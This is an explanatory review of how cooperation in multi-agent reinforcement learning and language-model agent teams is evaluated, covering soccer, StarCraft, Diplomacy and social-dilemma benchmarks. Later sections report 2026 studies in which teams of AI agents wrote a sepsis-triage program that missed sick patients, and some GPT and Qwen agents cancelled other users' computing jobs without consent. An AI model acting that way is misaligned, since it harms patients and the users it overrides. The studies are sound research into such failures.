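DeepMind's humanoid soccer study measured a teammate's influence on a player by moving the teammate instead of changing its action. Liu and colleagues found that this influence grew during training, but the opponents' influence grew even faster. After five hours of training, moving the ball affected a player 700 times as much as moving an opponent, and by the end only about 10 times as much. Much of the teammate's growing influence may therefore come from players learning to take account of everyone on the field, rather than from learning to cooperate.

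Jaderberg and colleagues ran a finer but less specific test in Capture the Flag. They calculated how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would affect the agent's choice of action and its prediction of future reward. The prediction was sensitive to flags, other players and the on-screen display, depending on the situation. This shows which parts of the image the agent used, but not how it would respond if its teammate did something different.

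Strong influence can also be harmful, as when a player keeps blocking a teammate's path. *MAGIC* (multi-step advantage-gated causal influence, 2026) is a training method that combines influence with advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the agent's usual choice.

### Passing, spacing and scoring chances

Liu and colleagues also measured teamwork as a soccer analyst might. At regular points in training, they had the three best humanoid players in a population each play 100 matches of 90 seconds against a fixed set of opponents not used in training.

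| Statistic | Definition | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | 1 minus the time both teammates are within 2 m of the ball, divided by the time at least one is | Fell during the first day, then rose above 0.85 |
| Pass frequency | Share of touches that are passes of at least 5 m | Rose to 6% |
| Pass range | Share of passes that travel at least 10 m | Rose from under 20% after a day to about 40% |
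| Spread | Share of time teammates are at least 5 m apart | Fell during the first day, then rose slightly after a week |
| Off-ball scoring opportunity | Estimated chance that a pass to the receiver leads to a goal | Rose |

If at least one teammate is near the ball 60% of the time and both are near it 9% of the time, division of labour is $1 - 0.09/0.60 = 0.85$. Teams that crowd the ball get a low value.

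Off-ball scoring opportunity is a measure from human soccer analysis. It multiplies three estimates for a place on the field: the chance that the ball goes there, the chance that the receiver controls it, and the chance of scoring from there. If these are 0.05, 0.8 and 0.3, the result is 0.012. Unlike the score or the win rate, the measure gives a player credit for a good run even if no goal follows.

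The players earned no direct reward for any of these statistics, so the improvements are good evidence that they learned teamwork by trying to win. But the statistics also depend on individual skill. The researchers re-estimated running speed, ball speed and the chance of scoring at each stage of training, so off-ball opportunity could rise because players had become better at shooting from the same positions. They also counted any two consecutive touches by teammates as a pass if the ball travelled far enough, so a lucky rebound could count.

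Across populations trained in four different ways, players who passed more often and further tended to have higher Elo ratings. But passing may not have caused the wins. Two of the training methods produced players who moved badly, and such players would both pass less and lose more.

In games without a ball, researchers have to decide what counts as good teamwork. *HLSMAC* (2025), a set of StarCraft scenarios, adds measures such as damage to important targets and the share of units that survive. Damage to important targets was most closely linked to win rate, while how often units used special abilities had a weaker link. However, the measure most closely linked to win rate may add the least information beyond it. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a benchmark for battles between teams, can record 11,192 values per game alongside Elo. Of these, 81% record who did what to whom, such as which healer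 helped which ally. With so many values, some will differ between two teams by chance, so researchers need to choose the relevant ones before seeing the results.

Even a sensible measure can mislead by itself. Cardei and colleagues compared two teams of warehouse robots. Robots on one team almost never got in each other's way, but the team made only 0.12 deliveries per episode. The other team had 14 times as many blocked movements and made 2.7. In their task-sharing game, a penalty for clashes reduced the clash rate by 4% to 22%, depending on the learning method, but changed the score by less than 0.4%. The score may miss an improvement in coordination, or those clashes may have hardly mattered. Cardei and colleagues advise against combining such measures into a single coordination score, because each one has to be interpreted alongside the others.

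### Winning by the clock

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) became one of the most popular tests of learned cooperation. It consists of small StarCraft II battles against the game's built-in program. Unlike in AlphaStar, a separate agent controls each unit. Winning takes tactics that look highly coordinated, such as focus fire, in which several units shoot one enemy until it dies before targeting the next.

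In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that received only the time step and their own identity number, so they couldn't see enemies or teammates. On some of SMAC's 14 maps, these agents won as often as agents with normal observations. They generally did worse on the others, but there were only four maps where neither of the two training algorithms produced a good policy.

The agents could win because every battle on a given map began with the same units in nearly the same places. Each agent could memorise a list of actions, such as "shoot enemy 2 at step 12", that fitted its teammates' lists. The agents had coordinated during training, but none of them responded to another during the battle. A high score on such a map doesn't show that a team could adjust if one unit started somewhere else.

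The revised benchmark, SMACv2, randomizes unit types and starting positions for each battle. It also replaces the original's uniform sight and attack ranges with ranges closer to those in StarCraft II. Ellis and colleagues found that agents given only the current timestep could no longer learn a good policy on any map.

Random starts force agents to look at the battlefield, but not necessarily to rely on each other. The researchers therefore added a harder version in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it. In the recommended setting, its teammates can never see that enemy, and they also lose the list of valid targets that the old benchmark gave them, so they have to infer where to shoot from what the first agent does. Teams came close to solving some of these maps when every agent could see every enemy in range, but they struggled to win even a modest share of battles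 in the recommended setting. The difference between the two results measures how well a team copes when its members have different information.

Recent results show how differently the old and new maps rank as tests. These win rates come from *MAGIC*, which compared its method with QMIX, which combines separate estimates of each agent's value, and MAPPO, a multi-agent form of the algorithm behind OpenAI Five:

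| Method | Old map "3s5z" | SMACv2, five Protoss units a side |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 92.4% | 36.8% |
| MAPPO | 94.1% | 47.5% |
| *MAGIC* | 97.8% | 66.5% |

On 3s5z, Ellis and colleagues found no difference between MAPPO agents with full observations and those with only the clock, so the high scores in the middle column are weak evidence of responsive teamwork. The right-hand column is more informative and still leaves room for improvement. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports significantly better results on SMACv2 than all the methods it was compared with.

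On SMACv2, the new method in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) earned slightly more reward than QMIX but won about as often. The paper treats reward as the better measure because the agents were trained to maximise it. That is reasonable for comparing learning algorithms, but higher reward without more wins is poor evidence of a better team.

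The redesign may also have changed less than its designers hoped. Tessera and colleagues used SMAX, a simplified re-creation of both benchmarks, to test whether one agent's private information helped predict another's actions. It did on six of nine old maps and two of three new ones, the same proportion. Three new maps are too few for a firm conclusion, and they did not include the version with hidden enemies.

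### Combining the measures

A sound evaluation of two Capture the Flag agents, for instance, would first measure each agent's win rate when it plays alone, with copies of itself, with the other agent and with outside partners, always against the same opponents. Where the results differ from the additive prediction, the partnership matters. Moving or hiding a teammate in the same games would show whether the players respond to each other, and a few statistics chosen in advance, such as how often one player covers the base while the other attacks, would show what they do. Training agents that observe only the clock would show how much of the score is possible without observing anything else. Repeating all this over several training runs would show whether the results are due to the training method or to one lucky team.

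None of the four systems has been evaluated this way. Their main reports don't include Shapley values or measures of how much teammates' actions depend on each other. The humanoid soccer players come closest, but Liu and colleagues don't report how a player from one of their three populations performs with a teammate from another.

| System | Strength | Unfamiliar partners | Influence of a teammate | Measures of teamwork |
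|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | TrueSkill for the whole team | Impressions of human teammates, no win rates | None | Predictions of which heroes would join an attack |
| Capture the Flag | Elo that adds up players' ratings | Win rates in mixed teams | Pixel sensitivity, not specific to teammates | Flags collected without opponents; how often agents followed, defended or waited |
| AlphaStar | Elo for single players; comparison of whole leagues | Does not apply | Does not apply | None on the field; Elo gains from adding exploiters to training |
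| DeepMind's humanoid soccer | Elo against fixed opponents | None | Effect of moving the teammate | Passing, spacing, division of labour and off-ball chances |
| RoboCup tournaments | Match results and goal difference | Drop-in player competition | None | Passing challenge; judges' marks for drop-in players |

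## Comparison with other games: what a shared team payoff leaves out

Even a thorough evaluation of a Dota 2 or Capture the Flag team would test only part of cooperation, because the rules of these games remove most of people's reasons for not cooperating.

### What teammates never have to settle

Teammates with the same payoff have nothing to bargain over and no reason to cheat each other. If one signals an attack, the other can believe it, since misleading a teammate could only hurt them both. They don't need binding promises or a reputation for honesty, although a reputation for playing a certain way would still help them coordinate.

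The teams are fixed, so players can't leave a bad partner or look for a better one. The two sides also have no reason to negotiate a truce, because any deal that helped one would hurt the other.

A small private reward can bring these problems back. Suppose two teammates, A and B, face opponents who always hunt for kills. Each teammate can hunt too or support the other. A win is worth 1 to each teammate and a loss −1. A sponsor also offers each teammate 0.15 for every match they spend hunting.

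| What the teammates do | Chance of winning | Payoffs to A and B without the bonus | Payoffs with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both support | 60% | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20 |
| A hunts, B supports | 55% | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.25, 0.10 |
| A supports, B hunts | 55% | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.25 |
| Both hunt | 50% | 0, 0 | 0.15, 0.15 |

Without the bonus, both players want the same outcome. With it, each player gets 0.05 more by hunting than by supporting, whatever the other does. But if both hunt, each gets 0.15 instead of the 0.20 they would get if both supported. This makes the team game a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a mixed-motive game, although the bonus is less than a tenth of the difference between winning and losing. Any bonus between 0.1 and 0.2 has this effect. With a smaller bonus, each player still does better by supporting, and with a larger one, both players do better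 if both hunt than if both support.

In a single match, players now have little reason to trust a promise to support, because the player who made it still gains by breaking it. Over many matches, players could stop supporting anyone who had let them down, so reputation and the freedom to change partners would matter. If the sponsor paid only one player, the two would have to bargain over the money.

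If sponsors paid all four players, even opposing teams could gain by agreeing that everyone will hunt. Evenly matched teams each win half the time whether all four players support or all four hunt, but hunting earns each player a bonus of 0.15 and supporting earns none. OpenAI ruled out deals of this kind in training by subtracting the other team's average reward from each player's reward.

People can have private interests even without a sponsor, as Tencent's survey of Honor of Kings players showed.

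### Agents with a reason to defect

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied what learning agents do when they face such temptations. Let $R$ be each player's payoff when both cooperate and $P$ when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$. The game is a social dilemma if

$$R > P, \quad R > S, \quad 2R > T + S, \quad \text{and either } T > R \text{ or } P > S.$$

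If $T > R$, players may defect out of greed, and if $P > S$, they may defect out of fear that the other will. Players in the sponsored game have both motives, since $T = 0.25$, $R = 0.20$, $P = 0.15$ and $S = 0.10$. In a sequential social dilemma, players make many small moves, so cooperation is a property of a whole policy rather than a single action.

In Gathering, one of the study's two games, two agents earn a point for each apple they collect. Each can also fire a beam that temporarily removes the other after two hits. Hitting the other agent earns no points, but an agent can collect apples alone while the other is out. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often if apples grew back slowly or if removal lasted longer. When learning changed how often they fired, they almost always fired more.

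In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and each earns more for a capture if both are nearby. The agents hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger.

Larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that in Gathering, aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, whereas in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Larger networks therefore helped agents learn the harder behaviour, whether or not it was cooperative.

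*Melting Pot* tests whether agents can handle such situations with strangers. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained agents in 21 games and then placed them in about 85 scenarios, most of them with unfamiliar players. They compared three learning algorithms that rewarded agents individually and, except in the zero-sum games, a "prosocial" version of each that shared rewards among all players.

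The prosocial agents did worse overall. In a game based on the stag hunt, where cooperating benefits a player only if the other player cooperates too, some of them scored about as well in training as agents with individual rewards, but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. This differs from failing to coordinate with an unfamiliar partner who follows different conventions, because a defector may predict the agent's behaviour perfectly and take advantage of it.

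In Clean Up, a river-cleaning game like the one Willis and colleagues used to test partial sharing, sharing rewards was still necessary, because only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. The unfamiliar players also earned more on average when they played alongside prosocial agents. Leibo and colleagues conclude that good agents will have to balance selfishness and generosity according to the situation. An agent trained for a fixed team with a shared payoff gets no practice at balancing the two.

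### Promises in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. Each turn, they negotiate in private and then all move at once. One player's unit can support another player's attack, but nothing forces players to keep their promises.

Meta's system Cicero played this game with people in 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain why they couldn't rely on self-play alone. An earlier self-play agent was superhuman in a two-player version without messages, yet it did poorly with several people because it had not learned what human allies expect. Cicero therefore predicted each player's policy $\pi_i$ by assuming that the player tries to maximise

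$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected result given the others' policies $\pi_{-i}$, and $\tau_i$ is a model of how people play after a given conversation. The last term penalises differences from human play, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A promise changes $\tau_i$, so Cicero gives the promise some weight, but it also accounts for whether the other player would gain by breaking it.

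In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England accepts and promises to withdraw a fleet, Cicero puts the probability of that withdrawal at 85% and moves its fleet back as agreed. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack about 90% of the time and keeps its armies on the coast. If England asks France to leave two territories undefended as part of the deal, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps the armies where they are.

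Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero averaged a score of 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. An equal share among seven players would be about 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. This is strong evidence that an agent can benefit from cooperating with people who are free to betray it, though Cicero needed records of more than 125,000 human games to do so.

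The results provide less evidence about reputation, because players could not see one another's usernames during games and Cicero evaluated its messages by their effect on moves in the current turn, not on a relationship over the rest of the game. Bakhtin and colleagues describe its messages as largely honest, but the score does not measure how often it kept its promises.

### Shared resources in 2026

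Current language models still struggle with the older dilemmas. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in versions of Clean Up and an apple-harvesting game with hidden rules. Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The copies could not send messages but could keep notes over five trials on the same map.

In the harvesting game, apples grow back faster when more are left nearby, but every team eventually picked them all. In the cleaning game, models often earned more as they discovered the rules, while fewer and fewer agents cleaned the river. Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most in both games. When the researchers put five different models together, one cooperative agent kept the river clean, which lowered its own score. In the harvesting game, no single agent could preserve the apples because the others kept picking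 them.

Each model played only three hidden configurations of each game, so small differences between models mean little. But every model failed to preserve the orchard, which is harder to dismiss. The strongest model described the dilemma in its notes, so its agents recognised the problem, but they had no way to agree on a limit without messages.

### Did researchers choose the wrong games?

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argues that AI research has paid too little attention to mixed motives. If two players have two options each and only rank the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the vast majority contain some common interest. Yet many of the field's most famous results came from chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, where one player can gain only at the other's expense.

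They also looked at which multi-agent papers researchers cite. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 10–15% of those citations went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. By 2020, they saw the field turning towards team games and games of pure common interest such as Hanabi and Overcooked. Both kinds of game leave out situations between pure conflict and pure common interest, where people have to decide whom to trust and how to make a promise credible.

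The citation figures show that machine learning leaned towards conflict more than other fields did, but not that conflict dominated it. Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers by keywords, which they call a rough proxy. The count of 144 games gives every ranking of outcomes equal weight, although some may rarely occur in life. Their argument is stronger when it rests on what agents can learn. A player who never meets a partner with different interests gets no practice at handling one, and *Melting Pot* showed what can happen as a result.

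Bakhtin and colleagues go further in a note on Dota 2, treating it as equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game because teammates can share unlimited information. On their view, Dota 2 has more in common with chess than with Diplomacy. Their claim about sharing information is too strong for OpenAI Five, whose heroes couldn't send messages of their choosing, though they did see nearly the same things.

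There is still a good case for team games, because opponents who improve along with an agent keep giving it harder practice. In King of the Hill, a team game in *Melting Pot*, some agents were trained directly against the strong players used in the tests and failed to learn to beat them. Agents trained by self-play had the advantage of opponents who started out weak and improved gradually. In Gathering, practice mostly taught agents to shoot more, which is not the same kind of progress.

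When teammates with identical payoffs fail to coordinate, researchers can also rule out a conflict of interest. In Wolfpack, by contrast, two wolves that hunt alone may be unable to coordinate, or they may get more reward by hunting alone. Larger networks hunted together more often, which shows that inability was part of the problem.

Wins are also easier to score than success in a mixed-motive game, where researchers must decide whose success counts. *Melting Pot* ranks agents by their own average reward, and the prosocial agents did badly by that measure. They would have ranked higher if agents had been judged by how well the unfamiliar players did.

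Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that methods from games of pure conflict can help elsewhere. One example is counterfactual regret minimisation, a way of learning from the moves a player didn't make, which researchers developed for poker and later used in mixed-motive games. Team games are therefore a sensible place to study coordination and develop learning methods. But the critics are right that success in team games is weak evidence of how an agent will treat a partner who has different goals.

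### Teams of language models with one goal

Developers now often split work among several language-model agents. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared organisations of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The organisations were better at reaching business goals but gave less attention to ethics and safety.

To find the cause, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked either one agent or a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model, to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and lower costs.

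With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a small gap on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on another.

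The coders had no private reward for ignoring the patients. Each kept to its own part of the program, and the team was less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, notice that it missed sick patients and try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Across the five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team on average, but the difference fell to 4 points after accounting for these three behaviours.

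That calculation may overstate the importance of the behaviours, because another model identified them from transcripts after learning how each run had ended. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The researchers' interventions on the sepsis task are better evidence. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program raised the team's score by 26 points, and also having the manager write a safety specification raised it by 32. Neither a group chat nor mutual review reliably helped.

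In team games, too, a necessary job can go undone because nobody takes it. B-Human's programmers guarded against this by preferring to send two robots to the ball by mistake rather than none. The team of coders had no such rule for safety, and often nobody took responsibility for it.

Similar agents can also fail by all doing the same thing. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose one of two services or waited. The group could complete eight jobs if at least six agents chose one service and at least two chose the other. Groups completed more jobs when each agent received a different number than when all nine received the same one. In two models, agents chose each service about as often in one condition as in the other, so the difference came from how their choices combined. Agents who must spread out can therefore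 do worse if they all react to the same signal, whereas two attackers who must pick the same wing need a shared coin toss.

### Agents that serve different people

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents with different users, who all needed something from the same limited resource. They compared a team with one agent per user to a single coordinator serving everyone, in 77 scenarios. These are some of the results for teams whose agents could send messages:

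| Shared resource | Measure | Model | Team | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 64% |
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for software changes | Share of the best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | GPT-5.6-sol | 57% | 93% |

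Some of what went wrong reflects a conflict of interest. With the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had a higher total value, so an evaluation based only on the group's score would reward agents for overriding other people's work.

Much of the rest looks like poor coordination. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In another set of scenarios, agents placed group orders or made bookings, and one user had a special request. The agent that completed the order had almost always been sent the request, but often acted before the message reached it. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Claude Opus 5 runs, compared with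 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged.

More communication did not always help. At the clinic, Claude Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 70% with them. In game theory, a team that plays optimally can't do worse with an extra channel, because it can ignore the channel, but these agents did not play optimally. Over all the clinic scenarios, the messaging teams' success rose to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%, with strict instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call.

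The comparison with a coordinator changes two things at once, because the coordinator sees every request together and has no separate user to favour. To measure the effect of conflicting interests alone, researchers would need to compare teams that have the same information and tools and differ only in whether their agents serve different users or share one goal.

The study's remedies offer a partial test. In the software queue, a team with a leader beat the coordinator, and Claude Opus 5 agents did about as well as that team once they all knew the release manager's order of priority. With the computing budget, teams of four or eight also beat the coordinator after the researchers added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to put the most valuable work first. In both cases, the researchers supplied a common ranking of whose work mattered most, which made the situation more like a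 team game.

Paliskara and colleagues warn that such a leader may not exist when agents from different users meet in a shared system. A company can appoint a safety lead for its own agents, just as OpenAI could decide how its heroes shared rewards. People who send separate agents must first agree on who leads and whose requests take priority, and some may do better without an agreement.
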